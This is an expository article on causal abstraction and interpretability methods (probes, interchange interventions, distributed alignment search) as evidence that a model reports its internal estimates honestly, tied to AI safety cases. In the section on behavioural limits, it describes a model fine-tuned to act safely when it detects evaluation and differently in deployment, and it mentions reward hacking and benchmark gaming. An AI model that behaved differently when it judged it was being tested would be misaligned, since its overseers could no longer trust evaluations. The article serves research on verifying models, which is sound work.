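# Causal abstraction and claims that a model represents something and reports it honestly

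## What the claim says and why behaviour alone does not settle it

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. Machine learning researchers use it to explain neural networks. They propose a small, readable diagram of causes and effects, then check whether the network behaves as the diagram predicts when they change its internal workings. The theory matters to AI safety because many safety arguments rely on a claim of the form "the model represents X and reports it faithfully". X might be the answer to a question, the model's confidence in that answer, or whether the model has deleted a file its user wanted to keep.

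The claim that a model represents X and reports it honestly combines three claims. First, some internal state of the model carries X, meaning that the state differs when X differs. Second, the model uses that state in its further computation. Third, the report depends on that state and not on irrelevant factors, such as who is asking or whether the question looks like part of a test. The second claim is easy to overlook. If a state feeds only the report, while the model's actions depend on something else, the report accurately describes that state but not what the model acts on.

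### Networks, causal models and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer is a fixed arithmetical procedure that takes the lists from the layer below, mixes information between positions in the text and passes on new lists. The list at one position after one layer is called an activation vector, and its entries, commonly several thousand, are the activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Apart from the text itself, anything the model has computed on the way to its answer must be somewhere in these vectors, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent.

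A causal model consists of variables and rules for computing some of them from others. In a car with central locking, for example, the button on the key drives a bolt, and the bolt closes a switch that lights a lamp on the dashboard. The button, bolt and lamp are the variables, and two rules connect them. The rules also determine what happens after an intervention, which means setting a variable by force. If someone jams the bolt open and presses the button, the lamp stays dark. Connecting the lamp straight to the battery lights it without moving the bolt.

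Now suppose a mechanic has wired the lamp to the button instead of the bolt. Each press of the button still shuts the bolt and lights the lamp, so an observer who records a thousand lockings gets the same results as for a properly wired car. Jamming the bolt open reveals the difference, because pressing the button in the miswired car then lights the lamp even though the door is unlocked.

A neural network is also a very large causal model, with activations as its variables and layers as its rules. Researchers can intervene on it more cleanly than a mechanic can on a car, because they can overwrite any activation with any number and let the remaining layers run.

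### What a probe can establish

Researchers who want to know whether a network carries X often start with a probe, a small classifier trained on activation vectors. For a probe of truth and falsehood, they collect a few thousand statements, run each through the network and save the activation vector h at some layer. They then fit a list of weights w and a threshold t so that the weighted sum w·h lies above t for true statements and below it for false ones, and test the probe on statements they did not use for fitting. If it sorts 95 per cent of them correctly, a simple rule can recover the label from the vector.

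A probe's high score is evidence that the state carries X, or at least something that correlates with X. For example, the true statements in the collection may use more familiar combinations of words. A probe that detects familiarity instead of truth will then score just as well until someone tests it on true statements with unfamiliar wording.

A probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network uses the state the probe reads. A network could have two internal numbers, p and q, that both equal 1 when X holds and 0 when it does not, and compute its output from q alone. A probe on p would detect X perfectly, but changing p would not affect the output. Real layers have thousands of entries, which leaves plenty of room for unused copies like p, and training does not directly penalize copies that don't affect the output.

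A probe only reads the network's state, so testing whether p matters requires changing it. The standard way to do this in causal abstraction is the interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's state from a run on one input into a run on another.

### Truthful, honest and grounded reports

The requirement that the report depend on the state needs some care, because "faithful" can refer to several properties that a person might want in a report. Suppose Ana has borrowed a friend's car. The friend phones to ask whether it is locked, and Ana replies, "Yes, I think so." Her report is truthful if the car is locked. It is honest if she believes the car is probably locked, whether or not it is. It is grounded if her belief produced the answer.

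An answer can easily have some of these properties without the others. If the lock failed after she walked away, her answer is honest and grounded but false. If she remembers leaving the car open and says yes to avoid an argument, but a passer-by has since shut and locked it, her answer is true but dishonest.

In the case that matters most for AI, an answer matches a belief that had no part in producing it. Ana says yes to every question of this sort to get off the phone, and this time she happens to believe it. Her answer counts as honest by the definition above, but she will say yes again tomorrow, when she thinks she left the car open. An answer can also depend on a belief without matching it. A contrarian who always states the opposite of what she thinks gives answers that always depend on her beliefs but never agree with them. Anyone who wants to rely on reports in new situations needs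 them to match the speaker's beliefs and to depend on those beliefs.

A quiz with known answers measures a language model's truthfulness. A model can fail out of ignorance without being dishonest, and it can pass by giving whatever answer the examiner would mark as correct. Measuring honesty requires independent evidence of what the model itself treats as probable. Formal definitions of honesty provide for this by making the language model's estimate a variable in a causal model. Measuring groundedness requires intervening on that variable.

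### Why a safety case needs the definition

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them, and AI developers now publish related documents. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) offer a template for such documents under the rules of California, New York and the European Union. They recommend that a company make the case for safety whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

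They sort the evidence into means (what the model can do), motive (whether it is disposed to misbehave) and opportunity (what its access and supervision allow). Interpretability results, which come from looking inside the network, count as evidence about motive. So do tests that tempt the model to misbehave, logs of observed misbehaviour, and incidents of reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

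Suppose the part on motive argues that the model did not tamper with the code because staff asked whether it had, it answered no, and it is honest. This argument depends on what "honest" means. If it means truthful on a benchmark, the developer has established honesty only for questions whose answers somebody already knew, and the question about tampering is not one of those. If it means that the model's answers match its own internal estimate, the developer has to state which internal state is the estimate and how to read it. The argument then also needs the premise that the model's estimate of what it did is accurate.

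*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, borrows three terms from systems engineering. A specification is a specific definition of the behaviour that people want from a system. Verification means giving justifications or guarantees that the system meets its specification, so a developer has to specify honesty before verifying it. Validation includes asking whether the specification itself meets people's needs. This is a separate step because a developer could verify that a model meets an exact definition of honesty even if that definition is wrong.

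### What finite tests can tell apart

Song and colleagues include intended behaviour, goals and values in their definition of alignment, and add that the emphasis at present tends to be on behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes the drawbacks of that emphasis in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. The paper treats a test suite as a measuring instrument and examines which hypotheses about a model it can distinguish.

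A hypothesis θ fixes how the model would act in every possible interaction. An evaluation E shows the examiner only a finite set of interactions, H_E. The model may also respond to a signal z that correlates with the evaluation, for instance the typical phrasing of test prompts. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The examiner observes behaviour only on H_E.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some on which the model's behaviour depends on z.
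- Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, give identical behaviour on H_E and different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test that relies only on behaviour under E can tell θ from θ′, however much data it collects. The probability of any record of the evaluation is a product of the probabilities of the examiner's prompts and of the model's responses, averaged over z. The two hypotheses give the same response probabilities on H_E, so every factor is the same under both, and therefore every record has the same probability.

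The assumption about θ and θ′ nearly contains the conclusion, and the proof never needs the assumption about z. Sensitivity to tests is a simple mechanism by which a real model could come to match a safe one on H_E and differ from it elsewhere. So the interesting question is whether such pairs exist in practice, and Santos-Grueiro builds two.

In one simulated grid, an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but are present only half the time in deployment. A robust agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. A conditional agent follows the safe path when the density of guardrails is above 0.9 and takes a risky shortcut when it is lower. In 100,000 test episodes each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the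 conditional agent 48.381%. The conditional agent has a threshold on a visual cue, and nothing in it resembles an intention to deceive.

For the other construction, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to print a "refuse" label when the opening instructions signalled an evaluation and a "comply" label when they signalled deployment. On new prompts, the model printed the intended label every time when the instructions were worded as in training, but in 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%) when they were reworded.

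Santos-Grueiro interprets the drop as a sign of uncertainty about which policy a given context will trigger. In 1,920 cases, however, the model printed no valid label, and all but one of the 960 valid labels were refusals. This breakdown supports the more modest conclusion that the switch to "comply" worked almost only on the exact training phrase. The experiment does establish that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model whose test results give no evidence about its other mode, but the paper makes no claim about how often training does this unintentionally.

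There is also an upper limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment, which depends on how much its observations reveal about which situation it is in. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model gives to any one set of actions in testing and in deployment, and let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the model's observations and the situation. If the two situations are equally likely beforehand, then V ≤ √(2·I). When the observations carry no information about the situation, I is zero and behaviour cannot differ. But the limit rises quickly with I, and 0.02 nats, about 3 per cent of the maximum, already permits a difference of 20 percentage points. The limit is therefore reassuring only for tests that are very hard to distinguish from deployment.

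Two models can give the same answers even though only one reports honestly. Suppose one model reports its own estimate of what is true, while the other gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct. Their answers match as long as the evaluator's judgement agrees with the model's own estimate, and differ where the evaluator is mistaken or ignorant. Those are the questions on which a developer would most like to rely on the model, but there is no reliable answer key for them.

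### How much alignment evidence carried in 2026

The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates what companies can currently use in place of such a key. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims. The most relevant here is that the models it covers are very unlikely to have unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment of them.

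Two of these supports yield the grade "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". The combined verdict is stronger than any of them, so the argument works only if the supports are at least partly independent. Evaluation awareness could undermine several at once, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities (means, in Delaney and colleagues' terms) were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training (which bears on motive). They thought Anthropic's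 report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. The finding is still uncomfortable, because an argument from limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable, and other evidence or arguments will have to make up for it.

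Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

Santos-Grueiro mentions evidence from inside the network as a possible way to separate models that behave alike. He cautions, however, that it is still an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial heuristic. Probes alone cannot solve this problem, since a probe can detect a copy of X that the network doesn't use. Causal abstraction is a stricter test because it compares the effects of intervening on the network with the predictions of a stated causal model. This can reveal whether the network's report depends on its representation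 of X.

But a network has no parts labelled "bolt" and "lamp". Someone has to propose the small causal model, decide which activations stand for which of its variables, and choose how many failed predictions to tolerate. Given these choices, can causal abstraction give "the model represents X and reports it faithfully" an exact meaning, and what would a developer have to assume for it to do so?

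## When a small causal model counts as an abstraction of a network

A definition of abstraction has to connect two models with no variables in common. A network's variables are activations, while a small readable model has variables such as "the two shapes match". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives such a definition and illustrates it with a network small enough to check by hand.

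### Two models and two maps

In the formal theory, a variable's mechanism is the rule that computes it, and its parents are the variables that the rule uses. If no variable in a causal model M is its own ancestor, the values of the variables without parents determine the values of all the others, and Run(M) is the complete list of values.

The readable model in the example is a circuit with seven variables. Its inputs A1, A2, A3 and A4 each equal 0 or 1. B1 equals 1 if A1 and A2 are the same and 0 otherwise, and B2 compares A3 with A4 in the same way. The output, C, compares B1 with B2, so it equals 1 when both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists use this task, with pairs of objects, to study abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but pigeons have not.

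A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If someone sets B2 to 1, B2 no longer depends on A3 and A4, and C equals B1. Supplying an input is also a hard intervention in this formalism, because the input variables have a default value of 0 and the experimenter overwrites it. An ordinary behavioural test is therefore an intervention on the inputs alone.

Call the network L, for low-level, and the readable model H, for high-level. The state map τ takes a complete list of L's values and returns a value for every variable of H. The intervention map ω takes an intervention on L and returns its counterpart on H. H is an exact transformation of L under these maps if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

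τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i)).

On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention and then runs the small model. Both routes must give the same value for every variable of H, including the intermediate ones.

The maps must also be surjective, so that every state of H and every intervention on H has a counterpart in the network. And ω must preserve order, meaning that if intervention j includes every setting in intervention i, the counterpart of j must include every setting in the counterpart of i. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which introduced exact transformations, gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose X1 equals 1 and the high-level variable Y is the sum X1 + X2. Setting X2 to 0 then corresponds to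 setting Y to 1, and setting both X1 and X2 to 0 corresponds to setting Y to 0. The second intervention keeps the first one's setting of X2 and adds a setting of X1, but its high-level counterpart changes the setting of Y from 1 to 0.

### A network small enough to check

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation need not assign a high-level variable to any particular place in the network. A claim that some internal state carries X needs that location. Constructive abstraction provides it by dividing the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, and ignoring any variables left over. Each group has a map from its activations to the value of its high-level variable. These maps determine τ and ω, and ω covers only interventions that set whole groups. H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an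 exact transformation of L under this τ and ω.

The example network has thirteen variables: four inputs x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four units each, and an output y. Every unit after the inputs takes a weighted sum of the layer below and replaces a negative result with 0.

- First hidden layer: h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3).
- Second hidden layer: k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = max(0, h1 + h2), k4 = max(0, h3 + h4).
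- Output: y = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4).

The grouping pairs each input of the circuit with the matching input of the network. It assigns h1 and h2 to B1, h3 and h4 to B2, and y to C, and it leaves out the second hidden layer. B1 is 1, or "same", when h1 = h2, B2 is 1 when h3 = h4, and C is 1 when y = 0.

For the input (1,1,1,0), the first hidden layer is (0,0,1,0), the second is (0,1,0,1), and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which translates to "different". The circuit also outputs "different", because the first pair matches and the second does not.

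In an interchange intervention, we can run the network on (0,0,0,0), where h3 and h4 are both 0, and copy those two values into the run on (1,1,1,0). The whole first hidden layer is now 0, so y is 0 and the answer changes to "same", even though the input still contains a mismatched pair. The matching intervention on the circuit sets B2 to 1, so C also becomes 1.

The reader can check two more swaps. On (1,0,0,1) the network's answer is "same", because neither pair matches. Copying in h1 and h2 from a run on (1,1,0,0) should change it to "different", with y = 0.01. On (0,0,1,1) the answer is also "same". Copying in h1 and h2 from (0,1,0,0) and h3 and h4 from (0,0,1,0) flips both B1 and B2, so the answer should stay "same".

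We can check all the remaining swaps with algebra. Let p = h1 + h2 and q = h3 + h4, so that y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)). When the inputs are 0 or 1, p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not, and q depends on the second pair in the same way. If p and q are equal, y is 0. If one is 1 and the other 0, y is 0.01. Every swap of these groups produces one of the four combinations of p and q, and the network agrees with the circuit in all four.

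Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Abstraction* that any grouping of this kind breaks down into three operations. The first removes the ignored variables, which in the example makes y a direct function of the first hidden layer. The second merges h1 with h2 and h3 with h4. The third merges values, so that (1,0) and (0,1) both become "different". Removing the second hidden layer from the description means that someone who knows B1 and B2 can predict the output without looking at that layer, even though every answer still passes through it.

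In the preprint of the same work, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe a larger hand-built network in which two input neurons encode each object as a triangle, a square or a pentagon. Their code checks the abstraction on all 81 inputs, on swaps from one source (6,561 pairs of inputs) and on swaps from two sources (531,441 triples), and the circuit's predictions hold in every case.

### Which interventions and inputs the result covers

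No input to the small network makes h1 and h2 both positive, but an experimenter can set both to 1 by hand. Because they are then equal, the rule for B1 maps them to "same". If the second pair matches, the circuit also outputs "same". But in the network, p is 2 and q is 0, so y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the answer is "different". The circuit is an exact abstraction only if the rule for B1 does not apply to such values. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow for this, since their group maps may be undefined for some combinations of activations and their version of constructive abstraction concerns values that arise from inputs.

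Researchers sometimes steer a language model by adding a large vector to its activations, which can produce states that no prompt would. An abstraction that holds for every swap between ordinary runs may not hold in those states.

The choice of interventions matters outside neural networks too. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe a vote by 99 people in three groups of 33, where a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. A high-level model that keeps only the group totals and the winner works well if the advertisements are the only things anyone can change. If someone can also set voter 3's vote directly, it is unclear what the matching change to a group total would be. Rubenstein and colleagues likewise warn that their examples would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions on the detailed model.

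The choice of inputs also needs care. The two weights of −0.99 are unnecessary when the inputs are 0 or 1, because |p − q| alone would separate the cases. They help when other numbers stand for the objects. On (5,2,1,0), p is 3 and q is 1. Both pairs are mismatched, so the right answer is "same", and the negative weights reduce y from 2 to 0. But on (200,0,1,0), y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, so the network outputs "different" although both pairs are again mismatched. In general, the network fails on two mismatched pairs if one difference is more than 199 times the other.

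So an examiner could test every possible swap among inputs of 0 and 1 and find no exceptions, yet the network could still depart from the circuit on other inputs. This limit parallels Santos-Grueiro's theorem about behavioural tests. Intervening inside a network distinguishes more hypotheses than asking it questions does, but verifying an abstraction on one set of inputs establishes it only for those inputs. To support a claim about honesty, the developer would have to include the situations in which they intend to rely on the model's reports, or give a separate argument for extending the result to them.

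### Why looser definitions were not enough

The definition's history explains its many conditions. Rubenstein and colleagues wanted to know when two causal models at different levels of detail can both be right about the same system. Their motivating example comes from medicine, where researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and got conflicting results from trials of different diets. Rubenstein and colleagues treat total cholesterol as the sum of a harmful type (LDL) and a protective type (HDL). One diet can raise the total through LDL and another through HDL, with opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect, and no exact transformation leads from the model with two types to a model with only the total. A variable in a description of a network fails in the same way if it lumps together internal states that have different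 effects on the output.

Exact transformation rules out total cholesterol, but Beckers and Halpern found that it is still far too permissive. The original definition applied to models with a probability distribution over background conditions and a list of allowed interventions. Suppose two unrelated models allow no interventions, and each gives a single background condition probability 1. A map that sends every state of one model to the one state that occurs in the other then satisfies the definition, so each model counts as an exact transformation of the other. To fix this, Beckers and Halpern required the relation to hold for every probability distribution.

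Another of their examples bears on whether a report depends on an internal state. Its two variables could be the bolt and the dashboard lamp of a car. In one car, the lamp copies the bolt, and the only allowed intervention is to set the bolt. In the other, the bolt and the lamp have separate controls, and the only allowed intervention is to set both to the same position. Suppose τ leaves every state unchanged and ω pairs "set the bolt" with "set the bolt and the lamp together". Each car then passes as a transformation of the other, although the lamp depends on the bolt only in the first. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) has a similar case, in which a high-level model qualifies despite lacking a causal link it should have.

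The trouble comes from choosing ω separately from τ, so Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ. Each intervention leaves only some states possible. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the states possible under the first exactly onto those possible under the second. If τ changes nothing, "set the bolt" can correspond only to "set the bolt", and the two cars are no longer equivalent. Beckers and Halpern also require τ to reach every high-level state. Without this condition, someone could add an always-on switch to the high-level model, invent any behaviour for the case where it is off, and still call the result an abstraction.

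Beckers and Halpern call the resulting relation τ-abstraction. It is a strong abstraction if every possible high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. It is a constructive abstraction if the high-level variables also correspond to separate groups of low-level ones. They expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice, and conjectured that strong abstractions are constructive under minor technical conditions.

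Later work widened the framework again in a more controlled way. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extended τ-abstraction to descriptions that are only roughly right. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) extended it to interventions that replace a mechanism with another function instead of a constant. Geiger and colleagues adapted the theory to neural networks by leaving out probability, since the networks they study are deterministic, and by allowing group maps that do not cover every value.

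Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, observe that there is no consensus on which of several closely related notions of abstraction suits which situation. They add a stricter one, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each high-level mechanism must match its own piece of the low-level model. In the small equality network, the gates have such pieces. Units h1 and h2 compute the first comparison, h3 and h4 compute the second, and the later units compare the results. It is an open question how often abstractions of other systems would meet this stricter requirement.

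### Translating the activations before grouping them

Training tends to spread a piece of information over many neurons and to store several pieces in the same neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier work on a network trained to do the equality task found no grouping of individual neurons that matched the circuit. The researchers did find a match after they rotated the activation space of a hidden layer, which means describing the same activations along different axes.

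*Causal Abstraction* contains a two-neuron example of why this helps. The inputs x1 and x2 are 0 or 1, and the network should output 1 only if both are 1. Its hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so (to two decimals) y1 = 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2 and y2 = −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2. The output is 1 when 1.28·y1 + 0.60·y2 equals 2, which happens only for the input (1,1).

Suppose an experimenter assumes that y1 carries x1. The base input is (0,1) and the source input is (1,0). Copying x1 from the source should have the same effect as the input (1,1), which gives an output of 1. But copying y1 alone sets both neurons to 0.94, so the weighted sum is about 1.77 and the output stays at 0. If the experimenter instead rotates the axes back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the neurons have values of 1.28 and 0.60 and the output is 1.

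The successful swap changes both neurons, and the values it writes depend partly on the base run, because the second coordinate has to keep its value. A hard intervention cannot do this, since it replaces mechanisms with constants. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduce a more general operation, the interventional, which takes the old mechanisms and returns new ones. They allow only families of interventionals that combine as hard interventions do. For example, the order of two interventions on different variables must not change the result.

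A translation is an invertible map from the network's variables to new ones, so it loses no information. H is an abstraction under translation of L if some permitted translation turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes the form now common in work on neural networks, in which researchers learn the translation from data. The learned translation is usually called an alignment map, where "alignment" means matching, not AI alignment.

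Whether a causal model counts as an abstraction of a network depends on which translations are permitted. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with another circuit for the equality task. It computes D1, which records whether A1 and A2 are the same, and D2, the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output C copies D2. Nothing depends on D1, so overwriting it never changes the output. A probe can find unused copies like D1 in a network.

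Yet the original circuit, in which C does depend on B1, is an abstraction under translation of this one. The translation sets B1 equal to D1 and makes B2 the answer to "are D1 and D2 the same?". It is invertible, and the translated mechanisms are exactly the three "same?" gates. But to "set B1 to 0", an experimenter has to both fix D1 at 0 and rewire D2, the part that produces the answer, so that it checks whether A3 and A4 are different.

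Someone who wants to know whether a model's report depends on its internal estimate would hardly accept this as evidence that D1 matters. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the second circuit implements the first in a minimal sense, but they add that not every true claim of this kind explains much. A rule that permitted only linear maps would exclude this translation, because whether D1 and D2 are the same cannot be computed as a weighted sum of them. Most interpretability research assumes linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map, though some in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do.

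The statement "H is an abstraction of this network" is therefore incomplete until its author specifies the interventions, the inputs and the permitted maps. The permitted maps are the easiest to leave out, and omitting them can weaken the claim the most. A theorem from 2025 implies that if the maps are unrestricted, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task.

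## Testing an abstraction by swapping activations between inputs

Researchers can use algebra to work out the result of every swap in the hand-built equality network, but not in a trained language model. For a language model, they sample pairs of inputs, perform an interchange intervention on each pair, and count how often the network gives the answer that the small causal model predicts.

### The test as a procedure

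Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, asked a language model whether a price lies within a given range. One small causal model for this task, H, has an intermediate variable L, which is true if the price is above the lower bound. H answers yes if L is true and the price is also below the upper bound. To test whether part of the network plays the role of L, a researcher takes these steps:

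1. Choose H, the variable L and a site in the network, such as the activation vector at one layer and one token.
2. Draw a base input and a source input. Suppose the base asks whether 1.50 lies between 2.50 and 7.50, and the source asks whether 9.50 lies between 3.50 and 8.50.
3. Work out H's prediction. On the source, L is true, because 9.50 is above 3.50. Force L to be true in H's run on the base. Since 1.50 is below 7.50, H now answers yes.
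4. Run the network on the source and save the activations at the site. Run it on the base, overwrite the activations at the site with the saved ones and let the remaining layers run.
5. Score 1 if the network's answer is yes, and 0 otherwise.
6. Repeat for many pairs and average the scores.

The average is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For n pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/n) · Σ [N(b ← s) = H(b ← s)],

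where N(b ← s) is the network's answer after the swap, H(b ← s) is the prediction, and the bracket equals 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. The formal definition averages over all possible pairs, so a score from a sample also carries sampling error. If H has several variables, the researcher can swap each of them from a different source in the same run.

The pair in the example is demanding because both questions have the answer no, but the predicted answer after the swap is yes. A site that has no effect on the output would fail, and so would a site that only holds the finished answer. Many other pairs are easier. A site with no effect passes whenever the prediction equals the base's own answer, and a site holding the finished answer passes whenever the prediction equals the source's answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, point out that the choice of source inputs largely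 defines the task, and their benchmark fixes in advance which source goes with which base.

The baseline for IIA is therefore the score from swaps along random directions, not 0. In the price task, that score is about 0.50 for some causal models and about 0.60 for others. IIA also usually has a ceiling below 1. If H always gives the right answer and the network gets 15% of the questions wrong, the network's output will also differ from H's on many of the swaps, whatever the site represents.

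### Learning where the variable is

Swapping a whole activation vector transfers everything in it, while swapping single neurons misses information that training has spread across many of them. Testing every group of neurons is impractical, since there are about 600 million ways to pick 16 neurons out of 32. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a learned one, called distributed alignment search (DAS).

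Suppose the activation vector h has d entries. DAS learns a rotation matrix R with d rows, which are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Multiplying h by R gives its coordinates along these directions, and the first k coordinates stand for the high-level variable. For a swap, DAS rotates the base vector and the source vector, replaces the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back. If k is 1 and the direction is v, the new vector is

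h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

Everything at right angles to v keeps its value from the base run.

Training adjusts only R and leaves the network and H unchanged. For each pair of inputs, H supplies the target answer. If the network gives that answer probability p after the swap, the cross-entropy loss is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. This loss changes smoothly with R, so gradient descent can reduce it. IIA can't be used this way because it changes only when an answer flips.

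The researcher has to choose the subspace size k. If k is too small, part of the variable keeps its value from the base run, and if k equals d, the swap replaces the whole vector and doesn't isolate the variable. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to run separate trainings with different sizes and keep the best. It then measures IIA on swaps that weren't used in training. Wu and colleagues' Boundless DAS learns the size along with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 for how much of it comes from the source, and training gradually pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

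The held-out test matters because R can have enough entries to fit chance patterns in the training pairs. For a vector of 4,096 entries, R contains 16.8 million numbers. A low score is also hard to interpret, because training may have stalled, the network may encode the variable non-linearly, or nobody may have proposed the right causal model yet.

Unlike a probe, DAS can't succeed by finding only an unused copy of X, because swapping that copy doesn't change the output. But DAS can combine the copy with another direction, which is a problem.

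### The trained equality network

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks that they had trained on the equality task, where the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Each network had three hidden layers and represented objects as random vectors. Each answered every test item correctly, including items with objects that were not in its training data.

They compared three causal models that all solve the task perfectly. One computes both comparisons as intermediate variables, another computes only the left comparison, and the third stores only the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the final step. With 16 units per layer and eight rotated dimensions for each variable, IIA in the first hidden layer was 1.00 for both comparisons, 0.90 for the left comparison alone and 0.52 for the first object's identity, where chance is about 0.50.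 When they searched over groups of neurons instead, the best alignment for both comparisons scored only 0.60.

In the second and third layers, IIA for both comparisons fell to 0.57 and 0.50, presumably because the network had already combined their results. These are training-set figures from the best of three runs. With 640,000 training pairs and only 256 entries in the rotation matrix, overfitting is unlikely to explain a perfect score.

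Geiger and colleagues then trained another rotation, within the subspace for the left comparison, to find the identity of the first object. It scored no better than chance, so the subspace apparently holds the result of the comparison and not the objects' identities.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". IIA reached 1.00 for a subspace matched to a variable recording whether one word implies the other. But a rotation within that subspace recovered the identity of a word with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. The subspace held the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. So a perfect IIA for "X is true" is compatible with a state that stores only the information needed to decide whether X is true.

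As a control, Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They took these results as evidence that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The results are also a reason for caution with language models, because their wide layers give DAS far more accidental structure to search.

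### Price comparison in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues studied this problem in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes if a price lay within a range and no otherwise. Prices ran from $0.00 to $9.99, and Alpaca answered about 85% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues had tried other tasks and other open models, but mostly struggled to find a task with intermediate steps that a model of this size could do in 2023.

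They proposed four causal models, each of which would answer every question correctly:

- The left-boundary model computes whether the price is above the lower bound.
- The two-boundary model computes this and also whether the price is below the upper bound.
- The midpoint model computes the middle of the range and compares the price's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- The bracket model passes on the range as a single variable and does the comparison at the end.

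Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these four, so the study is a good test of what swaps add. Wu and colleagues trained Boundless DAS on 20,000 examples at seven of the 32 layers and many token positions, then tested it on 1,000 new examples. The best IIA at any site was 0.90 for the left boundary and 0.86 for both boundaries, against a random baseline of about 0.50. It was 0.70 for the midpoint and 0.72 for the bracket, against a baseline of about 0.60. The boundary variables appeared around layer 10, shortly after the price in the text, and later at the final token, where Alpaca produces its answer.

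The transfer tests are stronger evidence than the headline scores. A rotation trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 reached an IIA of 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was still 0.83 when the researchers put an irrelevant sentence before the instructions, and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Even on questions that Alpaca got wrong, IIA was 0.71, which suggests that it was using much the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer.

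A control experiment shows why such transfer tests are necessary. Boundless DAS found alignments with an IIA of up to 69% in a randomly initialised network of the same design, which could not do the task at all. Always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. The method could also find a direction that made the random network output "dog" and "give". The IIA of all these alignments fell to 0% in the transfer tests.

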